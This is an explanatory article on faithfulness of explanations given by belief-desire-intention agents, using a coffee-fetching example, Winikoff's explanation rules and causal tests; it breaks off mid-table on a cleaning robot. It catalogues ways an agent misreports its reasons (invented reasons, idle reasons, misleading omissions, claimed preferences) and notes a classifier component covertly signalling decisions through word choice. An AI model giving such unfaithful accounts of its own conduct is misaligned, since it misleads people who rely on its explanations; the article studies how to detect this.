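# Faithful and unfaithful explanations of what BDI agents do

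## How a BDI agent chooses what to do

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by consulting explicitly stored beliefs, goals and plans. Researchers have built such programs since the 1980s. Because the program stores these as separate, readable items, a person can ask why it did something and get an answer made from the items that went into the choice. Most research on explainable AI deals with machine-learned models, as Winikoff (2026) points out in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, and much less deals with BDI agents.

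A BDI agent can store its reasons and still give a poor explanation. The explanation may include a reason that played no part in the choice, or so many reasons that the listener gives up. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about how the program gets from a goal to an action.

### Belief, desire and intention

The terms belief, desire and intention come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people decide what to do. A belief is information about the world, and it can be wrong. A desire is a state of affairs the agent would like to bring about. An intention is a commitment to doing something, and Bratman's main claim is that it is a separate state from belief and desire.

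Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued against reducing intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Intending both would be irrational, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that the person could carry out. In a later passage, quoted in the University of Oxford's *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Bratman says that a desire is "merely a potential influencer" of conduct and competes with other desires, but that once the person intends to play, "the matter is settled".

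Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for a program in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They were concerned that deliberation is slow and that the world may change while an agent deliberates. Commitment reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. Once it has decided to attend a meeting, for example, it can stop weighing whether to go. It works out how to get there, ignores options that would make it miss the meeting, and arranges other things on the assumption that it will attend. Its plan can also start out incomplete. An agent may decide to buy a book and leave the route to the shop and the choice of credit card for later.

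Bratman and his co-authors also distinguished the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes it only knows about, which are stored in a plan library. They used the word "plan" only for the adopted ones. Programmers mostly use "plan" for a recipe in the library, and "intention" for a plan that the agent has adopted and is carrying out.

### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Anand Rao designed AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, in 1996. Jason, a platform by Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini, runs an extended version of it. The programmer supplies some initial beliefs, perhaps some goals, and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be available) and a body (the steps). A plan for getting coffee from an office kitchen could look like this in Jason:

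```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable
    <- !getStaffCard; goto(kitchen); getCoffee(kitchen).
```

The first line starts with the trigger, a new goal of getting coffee. The context condition, after the colon, is a belief that a staff card is available. The second line is the body. The exclamation mark marks a goal, so `!getStaffCard` is a sub-goal that the agent still has to find a plan for. The other two steps are actions the agent can perform directly.

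The program runs in a loop. de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of the field, reduce the loop to updating events, updating beliefs, selecting plans and executing a step. With the plan selection opened up, one turn goes as follows:

1. The agent takes in what has happened since the last turn, updates its beliefs and picks an event to deal with, such as a new goal.
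2. It searches the library for plans whose trigger matches the event. These are the relevant plans.
3. It checks the context condition of each relevant plan against its current beliefs. Plans that pass are applicable.
4. It adopts one applicable plan. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If the event was a sub-goal of an intention already under way, the plan goes on top of that intention, which is therefore a stack of plans.
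5. It executes the next step of the topmost plan in one intention, then starts the loop again.

Jason handles one pending event per turn, according to lecture notes from the University of Liverpool. An agent with several pending events therefore spreads its decisions over many turns, and it spends much of any run carrying out steps of plans it adopted earlier.

How an agent handles negative beliefs matters a good deal for explaining what it does. In many BDI languages, as de Silva and his co-authors describe, the agent stores only positive facts, and a condition such as "Ann is not in her office" passes whenever the agent has no stored belief that she is. An agent can therefore behave the same way whether it believed Ann was out or had no information that she was in. Jason also permits explicit negative beliefs, and it can annotate a belief with its source and the time the agent acquired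 it.

The other detail is the choice in step 4, since several plans may pass their context conditions. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues observe in *No Pizza for You* that BDI languages often leave this choice to the programmer, who may settle it by the order of the plans in a file. Suppose a programmer puts the kitchen plan first because kitchen coffee is free. The agent will go to the kitchen whenever it can, but its processing never involves cost, because the programmer compared the costs before the program ran. The paper proposes making such comparisons explicit by annotating plans with their effects on values such as health, wealth and sustainability. A solver then selects the course of action that best serves the values that currently matter most. In the paper's example, a care robot chooses a meal for an elderly person, where pizza scores high on what the person desires and a frozen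 meal scores best on health.

If an action fails, the plan that contains it fails too, and the agent looks for another way to achieve that plan's goal. If there is none, the goal also fails, and the agent looks for alternatives further up.

### The coffee agent

In *Why Bad Coffee?* (journal version 2021, short summary 2022), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues introduced a small example that later work has reused. An academic is visiting colleagues at another university and wants coffee, which she can get in three ways.

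| Option | Context condition | Steps | Coffee and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a staff card; go to the kitchen; get coffee | Poor, free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office; get a coffee pod; get coffee | Good, free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop; pay; get coffee | Very good, expensive |

The first step of the kitchen option is a sub-goal with two plans. The agent can fetch its own card if it has one, or use a colleague's if a colleague is available. Actions also have pre-conditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and post-conditions, which hold afterwards. To get coffee in the kitchen, the agent must have a card and be in the kitchen. These are the post-conditions of fetching a card and walking to the kitchen.

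A goal-plan tree shows all this in a diagram. The goal of getting coffee is at the top, the three options are below it, and each option branches into its sub-goals and actions, with actions at the tips. Some branchings mean "do all of these", either in a fixed sequence or in any order. Others mean "do one of these", and Winikoff distinguishes three cases of this kind. The agent may choose freely among the available options; it may go through them in a set order and take the first whose condition holds; or the conditions may be mutually exclusive, so that at most one option is available. An agent that follows the order of plans in a file is an example of the second case. The coffee agent chooses freely, both among the three sources of coffee and between the two cards.

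The tree covers everything the agent could do. What it did on one occasion is the business of an execution trace, a time-stamped record of the beliefs held, the plans adopted and the actions performed in one run. (Winikoff uses "trace" more narrowly, for the sequence of actions alone, and keeps track of which conditions held separately.)

Take one run. The agent has its own staff card, a colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is out, which the agent explicitly believes. It fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. In outline, the trace looks like this:

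| Turn | Goal to deal with | Conditions checked | Plan adopted | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get coffee | Staff card available: yes. Ann in office: no. Money: yes | Kitchen coffee | None yet; the first step raises the sub-goal of getting a card |
| 2 | Get a staff card | Own card: yes. Colleague available: yes | Own card | Fetch own card |
| 3 | None new | None | None | Go to the kitchen |
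| 4 | None new | Has card: yes. In kitchen: yes | None | Get coffee |

The agent made two choices, in turns 1 and 2. Ann's absence ruled out her office in turn 1, before the agent had touched the card. The record needs to include times because the agent's beliefs can change after it makes a choice. If Ann had come back while the agent was on its way to the kitchen, a check of its beliefs at the end of the run would show her in her office, even though her earlier absence would still be part of why it fetched the card.

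It also needs the agent's preferences, since in both turns two options passed the check. In turn 1 the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop because the kitchen is cheaper and nearer. The academic in the 2021 example puts coffee quality first, then money, then distance, so with Ann out and money in his pocket he goes to the shop. He has the same goal as the coffee agent and the same beliefs about Ann, the money and the staff card, and differs only in his preferences. In turn 2 the coffee agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, but Winikoff's example gives no reason for that preference.

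### Desires, beliefs and valuings as reasons

An explanation of an action consists of explanatory factors, each of which is one reason. Winikoff and colleagues take the three main kinds of factor from the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behaviour.

A desire, when given as a reason, is a goal the agent was pursuing when it acted, such as "I wanted kitchen coffee." This usage is looser than Bratman's. The agent had already settled on the kitchen by the time it fetched its card, so Bratman would call this an intention.

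A belief given as a reason is a condition that the agent believed to be true or false and that affected its action. Some beliefs made the action possible, such as the belief that the agent had its own card. Others ruled out an alternative, such as the belief that Ann was absent.

Malle defines valuings, the least familiar of the three, as reasons that "directly indicate the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome"; a liking for snow is an example. A program has no affect, so Winikoff and colleagues replace it with a preference among options, which can depend on annotations for quality, cost and distance. "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" is a valuing. Neither a desire nor a belief can explain the choice of kitchen coffee here. The shop would have satisfied the desire for coffee just as well, and the belief that the agent had money, if anything, favoured the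 shop.

Suppose someone who watched the run asks the agent, "Why did you fetch your card?" Here are three answers it might give. The long one states in plain English the six factors that Winikoff lists for this run.

- A long true answer: "I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen. I had my own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. I preferred my own card to a colleague's, and I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee."
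- A short true answer: "I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen."
- A short false answer: "I had no money for the coffee shop."

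## What makes an explanation faithful, and how to test one

"I had no money for the coffee shop" is false because the agent believed it had money when it chose. A look at the trace is enough to find that out. Other faults are harder to see, and it helps to ask four separate questions about a stated reason:

1. Was it true of the agent at that moment? The agent must have had the belief, goal or preference when it made the choice. Acquiring it later doesn't count.
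2. Did the processing use it? The coffee agent may believe that it is Tuesday, but no step of its choice consulted the day of the week.
3. Would the action have changed without it? An agent can check a condition and then do what it would have done anyway.
4. Does leaving other reasons out mislead? This question is about the explanation as a whole. Every stated reason can be true, used and decisive, and the listener can still come away with a false picture.

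An explanation is faithful if the agent's own processing used the stated reasons in the run being explained. This definition covers truth and use, but leaves open how much weight to give to difference-making and omission. Most disagreements about faithfulness are about those two.

### Faithful and plausible

None of the four questions is about whether an explanation is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Later papers still start from this account of the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the definitions to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to work from 1985.

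Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) were most worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it. Because this belief has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

A tester also can't measure faithfulness by how well people perform with the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works.

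They also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is weaker for BDI agents, because someone can check a single stated reason against the execution trace without understanding the whole program, though not by reading the explanation alone.

The warning that "inherently interpretable" systems may not give faithful explanations applies fully to BDI agents. Researchers once assumed that attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight its inputs, were inherently explanatory, but later studies cast doubt on this. A BDI agent's readable design doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful, so they have to be tested.

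Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will diverge from what the model does on some inputs. For a BDI agent, a single statement can be plainly right or wrong, since the agent either believed that Ann was out or didn't. The explanation as a whole can still be more or less faithful, depending on how much it leaves out and how much that matters.

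Later the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They looked at text classifiers in which one part selects some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. By the usual definition the selected words are a faithful explanation, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of words, for instance by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. To test this, they trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For one system, on film reviews with two classes, it was right 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor relied on the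 pattern, but nothing in the usual definition rules that out. They proposed "aligned faithfulness", which also requires the causal steps behind a decision to match the intentions that people will read into them.

The names in a BDI program create a similar problem, because the interpreter only matches a goal's name against other names. If a programmer had called the kitchen plan's goal `saveMoney`, the agent could report that goal correctly from its trace, and listeners would assume it had compared prices.

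Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the vagueness to lists of factors, which can mean either that the decision depended on those factors or that they were enough to produce it. Measures built on the two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that before choosing a measure, a tester has to decide what the explanation is supposed to assert and justify that decision by how the explanation is used.

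The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a further difficulty in testing language models. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so testers rely on indirect tests that can reach different conclusions. A BDI agent's trace removes much of that difficulty, but it doesn't settle what "because" means in an explanation.

### Three standards for what to report

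One standard is that an explanation should report everything the run used. Its advantage is that nobody can slant the account by choosing what to mention. A developer looking for a fault doesn't know in advance which reason will matter, and an auditor can compare the whole list with the trace. The standard also forces the explanation to follow the actual run, as Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues require in *AgentSpeaX*.

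A complete list can be long, but the more serious objection is that it can mislead. Suppose two versions of the coffee agent both rank price first, so both prefer the free kitchen to the shop. The office-first agent ranks quality second, so it prefers Ann's coffee to the kitchen's. The kitchen-first agent ranks distance second, so it goes to the kitchen, which is nearest, whether or not Ann is in.

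When Ann is out, both agents fetch their own card and go to the kitchen. Under Winikoff's rule for a free choice, an explanation includes the failed condition of every unavailable option, whether or not the agent would have taken that option. Both agents therefore give "Ann was not in her office" as a reason. Someone who hears this from the kitchen-first agent will reasonably but wrongly conclude that it would have gone to Ann's office if she had been there, even though every statement in the explanation is true.

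**A faithful explanation can be selective, as long as it is true and does not mislead.** This allows explanations short enough for people to take in. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which deals with explanations worded by generative models, distinguishes simplifying from misrepresenting: an explainer may leave out detail, and more of it when little is at stake, but may never give a reason that the system being explained does not support.

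"I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen" passes that test for both agents. But from the office-first agent, it suggests that the agent likes kitchen coffee, when the kitchen was only its second choice. So the second half of the standard, "does not mislead", is also necessary. Whether an explanation misleads depends on the listener, so no record of the agent's processing can settle it. This explanation may mislead a stranger, but it will not mislead a colleague who knows that Ann is away.

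An explainer can also abuse the freedom to select reasons. American lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and as Shanklin and colleagues describe, the official interpretation of the rule forbids them to leave any of them out. These notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination. A lender free to pick among its true reasons could name a harmless one and omit a protected characteristic such as race.

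One standard is that an explanation should report whatever lets the listener predict the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance provides the best case for this standard. Someone who takes the stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. These attributions of belief and desire are justified if they predict well, and the person making them need not know anything about the mechanism inside.

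Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, reach a similar standard from research on how people understand each other. They count an explanation as successful if it leaves the listener with a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. Faithfulness can help with this but in their view is not necessary, since people routinely accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct. This is a sensible standard for someone who works next to a robot and wants to know what it will do next.

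We can understand an agent as long as it behaves as if it had certain beliefs, but to explain its own actions, the agent needs actual beliefs and goals to report, because different reasons can lead to the same action. An agent might fetch its card because it wants coffee or because a guard has asked to see the card, and an observer who sees only the fetching can't tell which.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer describe two models of a job candidate for negotiation training that behave identically, so no amount of observation could tell them apart. In the first model, the candidate proposes a 40-hour week because it has the goal of exploring both sides' wishes about working hours. In the second, it makes the same proposal because it wants enough time to prepare for a trip around the world. Harbers and colleagues preferred the second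 model because its explanations seemed much more useful to trainees. Either explanation would predict the behaviour of both models equally well, but citing the trip to explain the first model's proposal would be unfaithful because that model contains no goal about a trip.

This example also counts against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in many tests of machine-learned models: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A test based on that assumption would treat the difference between the two candidates' explanations as a fault, even though each explanation matches its own model's goals.

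Prediction also depends on which situations the listener has in mind. Someone who hears "I get the cheapest coffee" will correctly predict what both the office-first and the kitchen-first agent do until Ann comes back. Listeners' ratings of an explanation do not measure how well they can predict. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reports Hase and Bansal's finding that the explanations users considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them.

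For an explanation given to a person, the true selection is the best of these standards, provided the full record stays available so that someone else can check the selection. How well listeners predict the agent's behavior is a good measure of what they have understood, but it can't replace a check for faithfulness, because a false reason can also lead them to accurate predictions.

### Testing a stated reason

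A test of faithfulness has to be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition on any such check, and cites a study of methods for explaining neural networks. If a method gives the same explanation after someone has replaced the network's weights with random ones, it has explained nothing about the network. For a BDI agent, three steps cover the four questions:

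1. Look each stated reason up in the trace, at the time of the choice.
2. Change one belief and re-run the agent.
3. Check what a listener would wrongly infer from the omissions.

Looking up a cited belief in the agent's trace shows whether the agent held that belief and whether it used it. The trace must record which conditions the agent checked as well as which beliefs it held, because an agent can hold a belief throughout the run without ever consulting it.

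To re-run a choice, the tester restores the agent to its state just before the choice, with the same beliefs, goals, preferences and intentions. The tester then changes one belief, lets the agent choose again and compares the results. If the agent chooses at random among equally good options, the tester needs many re-runs to compare how often it takes each one. The tester can check goals and preferences in the same way, by removing a goal or reversing a preference.

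The tester must choose the change carefully. Deleting "Ann is out" may change nothing in an agent that treats missing beliefs as false, so the tester has to add "Ann is in". Beliefs also depend on each other. Removing the belief that the agent has its own card while keeping "a staff card is available" is consistent only if a colleague has one.

If a belief can have many values, such as a belief about a price, whoever tests the explanation must also choose which value to change the belief to. American credit rules leave a similar choice open. Their official interpretation gives as examples comparing a rejected applicant with people who only just passed and comparing the applicant with everyone who applied. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the rejection.

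Debrief, which Lewis Johnson described in 1994, already used re-running to explain the decisions of simulated fighter pilots. It repeatedly altered the remembered situation and observed how the decisions changed. Its weakness was that it inferred the pilot's beliefs. As with the two job candidates, changing the situation from outside shows what the behaviour responds to, but different sets of reasons may produce the same responses, which is why the look-up comes first.

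The last step needs a listener, real or imagined. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people fill in whatever an explanation leaves out, and may do so wrongly. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a speed limit sign, so it drives at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. It then hits a bump that it could not have seen and crashes into a wall. A listener who isn't told about the debris may assume that the software ignores speed limits.

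A tester can find such mistakes by giving people the explanation, asking them what the agent would have done in changed circumstances, and re-running the agent in those circumstances to check their answers. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related exercise, Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, in which people predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation.

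We can apply the procedure to "Ann was out", given as a reason for fetching the card. The last version of the agent takes the first available plan in its file, and the programmer listed the kitchen plan first.

| Version of the agent | Was it true? | Did the processing use it? | What the agent does if Ann is in | Result for "Ann was out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-first | Yes | Yes, it removed the office | Goes to Ann's office | The belief made the difference |
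| Kitchen-first, checks every option | Yes | Yes, but the office would have lost anyway | Fetches its card | True but idle |
| First available plan in the file | Yes | No, it stopped at the kitchen plan | Fetches its card | True, idle and never consulted |

The office-first agent should mention that Ann was out, because otherwise a listener will think it prefers the kitchen. Mentioning Ann would wrongly suggest that the kitchen-first agent prefers the office, so it should either leave her out or say "Ann was out, but I would have gone to the kitchen anyway", which is true and not misleading. Winikoff's published example gives no preference between the office and the kitchen, so we can't tell from it which of these agents produced his run.

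### When two conditions would each have been enough

Changing one belief at a time gives the wrong answer when two conditions would each have produced the same result, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose Ann is out and her coffee machine is also broken. The office plan requires Ann to be in and the machine to work, so the office-first agent fetches its card. It still fetches the card if the tester only puts Ann back in her office, because the machine is broken, or only mends the machine, because Ann is out. On this test neither condition made a difference, and the agent seems to have passed over its favourite option for no reason. The agent goes to the office only when the tester changes both conditions.

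Two standard measures from machine learning disagree about such a case. Let *s* be the model's score for the decision it made, *x* the full input and *R* the set of reasons that the explanation names. In the form that Shanklin and colleagues give them, the measures are:

- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed), where higher is better;
- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept), where lower is better.

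To apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the coffee agent, let *s* be 1 if it fetches the card and 0 if it doesn't, and vary only the two conditions on the office, that Ann is in and that the machine works. The explanation given is that Ann is out. If Ann is in and the machine is still broken, the agent still fetches the card. The action therefore did not depend on her absence, and comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score. If Ann is out and the machine works, the agent also fetches the card. Her absence was therefore enough for the action, and sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score.

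Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that deals with cases like this, in versions of 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a simpler version in 2015. They represent a situation as variables linked by equations. In the coffee case the equation is:

card fetched = not (Ann in and machine working)

The definition still asks whether changing the candidate cause would change the outcome, but it lets the tester hold other variables fixed. The 2005 version allows the tester, within limits, to hold them at values they did not actually have. If the machine is held at "working", Ann's absence decides whether the agent fetches the card, and if Ann is held at "in", the broken machine decides it, so each counts as a cause. The 2015 version holds variables only at their actual values. Neither condition is then a cause alone, but the two together are the cause, and each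 is part of it. Both versions avoid the conclusion that nothing caused the action. Neither version counts Ann's absence as a cause for the kitchen-first agent, which fetches a card whatever the state of the office.

The method also handles a backup that the agent never needed. The coffee agent might say it went to the kitchen because it had its own card. Without that card, it would have borrowed a colleague's and gone anyway, so the simple re-run marks the answer as idle. But in the actual run the agent did not borrow a card. If we hold that fact fixed and remove its own card, it has no card, and the kitchen plan fails at the first step. The agent's own card, not the colleague's, was therefore a cause of the trip. The trace also supports this, since it records which card the agent fetched.

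The result depends on how much detail the equations include about the processing. Suppose the interpreter checks the office plan's conditions in order and stops at the first failure, so it finds that Ann is out and never checks the machine. The tester can add a variable for "rejected because of the machine", whose actual value is "no". If the tester holds that value fixed and changes Ann from out to in, the office becomes available, so under the 2015 version, only Ann's absence is a cause. An explanation of that run should mention Ann and not the machine. If the interpreter checked both conditions, a faithful answer is "Ann was out and her machine was broken, and either would have ruled out her office."

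All this makes testing more work. There are 1,023 ways to change one or more of ten yes-or-no conditions. A tester can usually start with the conditions that the trace shows the agent checking, and change several of them together when changing one at a time has no effect.

### Five ways to be unfaithful

Two errors in explanations are the easiest to miss because they look right to someone who knows the program. One is giving a design-time reason, which comes from reading the plan library instead of the trace. The same action can serve several goals in the library. The other is citing a preference the agent didn't apply, which comes from assuming that an agent must have preferred what it chose. Jason takes the first applicable plan by default, so under the rules Winikoff and colleagues give for Jason in *AgentSpeaX*, an explanation includes a preference only when there is additional information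 about one.

| Fault | What the agent says | What happened in the run | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | "I had no money for the coffee shop." | The agent believed it had money. | Look up the belief at the time of the choice. |
| Design-time reason that did not operate in this run | "I fetched my card to get kitchen coffee." | The kitchen plan does include that step, but this time the agent fetched the card to show it to a guard. | Look up which goal the agent was pursuing. |
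| Idle reason | "I fetched my card because Ann was out." | The agent would have gone to the kitchen with Ann in. | Change the belief and re-run, then try joint changes. |
| Misleading omission | "I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen." | The agent wanted Ann's coffee more, and she was out. | Ask listeners what it would do with Ann in, then re-run it. |
| Preference claimed where none was applied | "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee." | The agent took the first available plan in the file and compared nothing. | Look for a comparison in the trace. |

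## Computing a full explanation from the record of a run

The tests above start from an existing explanation, but an explainer can also compute one from the record of the run, which should keep out invented reasons. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff and colleagues, defines a function that takes a question of the form "Why did you do A?", the agent's goal-plan tree and the trace of one run, and returns a set of explanatory factors. If the agent never did A, the function returns a special value meaning that the question makes no sense. One algorithm computes the set in linear time, and another turns it into English.

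In 2026, Winikoff restated the core of the function as a list of set definitions and added a filter for contrastive questions. Without the filter, the definitions amount to five rules.

1. **Goals above the action.** Every goal above the action in the tree becomes a desire, except goals that the agent achieves by picking one of several options. Getting coffee is one of these exceptions, because "I wanted coffee" tells the listener less than "I wanted kitchen coffee".
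2. **Preconditions.** The preconditions of the action, and of every action the agent did before it, become beliefs, since without them the agent could not have got that far. The rule drops any precondition that an earlier step was bound to secure. An agent that gets coffee at the shop need not add that it was at the shop, because it had just walked there.
3. **The condition of the chosen option.** If the action or a goal above it has a condition, that condition becomes a belief.
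4. **The failed conditions of excluded options.** At a free choice, the rule reports the failed condition of every unavailable option. If the agent goes through its options in order, the rule reports only those that come before the chosen one. If the options are mutually exclusive, it reports none, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the others failed.
5. **Preferences.** At a free choice, each option that was available but not taken produces a valuing, which states that the agent preferred the option it took. The other kinds of choice produce no valuings, because only one option was ever open.

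### Deriving the six factors

In the run from the coffee example, the agent had its own card and some money, a colleague's card was available, and Ann was out. The goals above the action of fetching its own card are getting a staff card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. The table applies the rules to the question "Why did you fetch your own card?" In Winikoff's notation, D is a desire, B is a belief and V is a valuing, and the preferred option is on the right of the "<" sign.

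| Rule | What it finds | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Goals above the action | Of the three goals, only kitchen coffee is not a choice among options | `D:getKitchenCoffee` |
| Preconditions | Fetching its own card requires having one, and no earlier step secured that | `B:ownCard` |
| Condition of the chosen option | The kitchen option requires an available staff card | `B:staffCardAvailable` |
| Failed conditions | Ann's office required Ann to be in | `B:¬AnnInOffice` |
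| Preferences | A colleague's card was available | `V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard` |
| Preferences | The agent had money for the shop | `V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee` |

The rule for chosen options also finds `ownCard`, the condition for using the agent's own card, but the explanation is a set, so `ownCard` appears only once. The list omits the belief that the agent had money, although the last factor depends on it. Without money, the shop would have been unavailable, and the fourth rule would have reported "I had no money" instead of the preference. The short false answer about the coffee shop would then have been a correct factor.

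If someone asks the agent why it got coffee in the kitchen, the second rule filters out more factors. That action requires having a card and being in the kitchen, and the agent's two earlier steps secured both. The agent's possession of its own card remains because it was a precondition of the first step. Under the 2026 rules, preferences count only at choices above the action. The choice between the two cards is on a different branch, so five factors remain and the preference for its own card is not among them. The 2021 function also searches branches that the agent had already started on, so its full explanation would include that preference.

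### Preparation and failed attempts

The 2021 function can also return preparatory reasons, such as "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee there." A preparatory reason links an earlier action to a later one when the later action requires something the earlier one brings about and never happens unless the earlier one has happened first. Winikoff and colleagues extend these links through chains of actions and to whole goals.

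Going to the kitchen meets both conditions. The agent's fetching of its own card doesn't quite meet the second, because it could have used a colleague's card to get the same coffee. On a strict reading, the link belongs to the sub-goal of getting a staff card, whichever card the agent fetches.

Preparatory reasons come from the tree, and the agent may never have used them in its processing. The interpreter sends the agent to the kitchen because that is the next step in the plan. If we delete the last step, getting coffee, and re-run the agent, it still walks to the kitchen. It was the programmer who saw that the agent had to be there to get coffee. A planner that assembled its own steps from preconditions and post-conditions, by contrast, would choose the walk for the sake of the coffee. For an agent with ready-made plans, "My plan was to go to the kitchen and then get coffee" is a safer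 answer than a preparatory reason.

Failed attempts need a separate rule because a failure changes what the agent is choosing between. The function leaves the failed branch out of the ordinary rules and adds the failed attempt as a factor. In the paper's example, Jo, the visiting academic, sets out for Ann's office, but Ann has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, so he goes to the shop. His explanation is that he had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's machine. It is also true that Ann was not in her office when he chose the shop, but someone who heard only that might think he had known it from the start, and would not know why he walked to her office.

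The 2021 method can also use the annotations for quality, cost and distance to explain why the agent preferred an option. Suppose Jo starts near the shop and quality matters most to him. When asked why he paid at the shop, the program answers that he had money (a belief), that shop coffee has the best quality and quality is the most important attribute (a valuing), that he needed to pay to get coffee there (a preparatory reason), and that he wanted shop coffee (a desire).

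If quality and price matter equally and distance matters less, the program replaces the valuing with a statement that the shop is better than the other two on quality and distance. This is true but omits price, which matters as much as quality and counted against the shop. A listener could easily conclude that Jo doesn't care what coffee costs. The program handles another case better, explaining that the agent takes the kitchen coffee "despite" its poorer quality because it is cheaper and closer. An explainer should mention a drawback this way whenever the agent weighed one.

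### When the same plan runs more than once

A goal-plan tree contains each plan once, with one record of whether its condition held. This is enough if the agent gets coffee only once, but it can produce false explanations if the agent gets coffee again after conditions change. Suppose the kitchen-first agent, which prefers the kitchen even to Ann's office, gets coffee at nine, when Ann is out, and again at three, when she is in. It fetches its card both times, but the rules should explain the first occasion by Ann's absence and the second by the agent's preference for the kitchen even though Ann was in. A tree that stores one value for whether Ann is in will give the same explanation for both occasions, so one of them will be false.

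Recursion makes the problem worse. A robot that searches a room for garbage may have a plan whose last step is to start the same search again from the next position. The full tree for this plan would never end. If the programmer draws the plan once and lets it refer back to itself, the tree cannot record that there was no garbage on the first pass and some on the second.

In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff and colleagues replace the single tree with a record of plan instances. Each time the agent adopts a plan, the trace gets a new entry with the time, the goal and the particular values filled in. The trace also stores the agent's beliefs at each point and the steps it executed, which can be actions, sub-goals, changes to beliefs or tests of beliefs. A time is a position in the order of events and need not come from a clock. The user now has to ask about a particular occasion, as in "Why did you do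 X at time *t*?"

Each factor also has a time, and the rules take different factors from different times. Let *t* be the time of the action and *s* the earlier time when the agent adopted a plan that led to it.

| Kind of factor | Time at which the explainer looks |
|---|---|
| The goal the plan was for | *s* |
| The plan's own condition | *s* |
| Failed conditions of other plans | *s* |
| Preference over other available plans | *s* |
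| Preconditions of the action | *t* |

If Ann comes back during the walk to the kitchen, her return therefore has no effect on the explanation of the card.

The explainer is a separate program that builds the trace from the goals, actions and beliefs that the agent reports as it runs. Another agent can then send a message asking why. The asking agent suspends the intention that sent the question until the answer arrives. Because the explainer is outside the interpreter, the agent's reasoning cycle does not change.

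The time stamps also affect how the explainer should word a failed condition. Under the 2026 coffee rules, an explanation includes the condition of an option only if the agent knew that it did not hold. *AgentSpeaX*, like Jason, treats missing beliefs as false, so the entry for Ann's office may mean only that the agent had no information at time *s* that Ann was in. The trace does not establish that Ann was out.

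### The cleaning robot

Winikoff and colleagues tried their rules on a robot adapted from an example that comes with Jason. The robot moves from one slot of a grid to the next, picks up any garbage it finds and carries it to a disposal point. In the recorded run, it moves to the next slot at time 1, picks up garbage at time 2, moves towards the disposal point at time 3 and drops the garbage at time 4.

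The query is why the robot picked up the garbage at time 2, and the printed answer has eight factors. In the output, `ccond` marks the condition of a plan the robot adopted, and `ncond` marks the condition of an unavailable plan.

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `desire checkslot_rec@1` | At time 1 the robot adopted the plan of moving on and checking again. |
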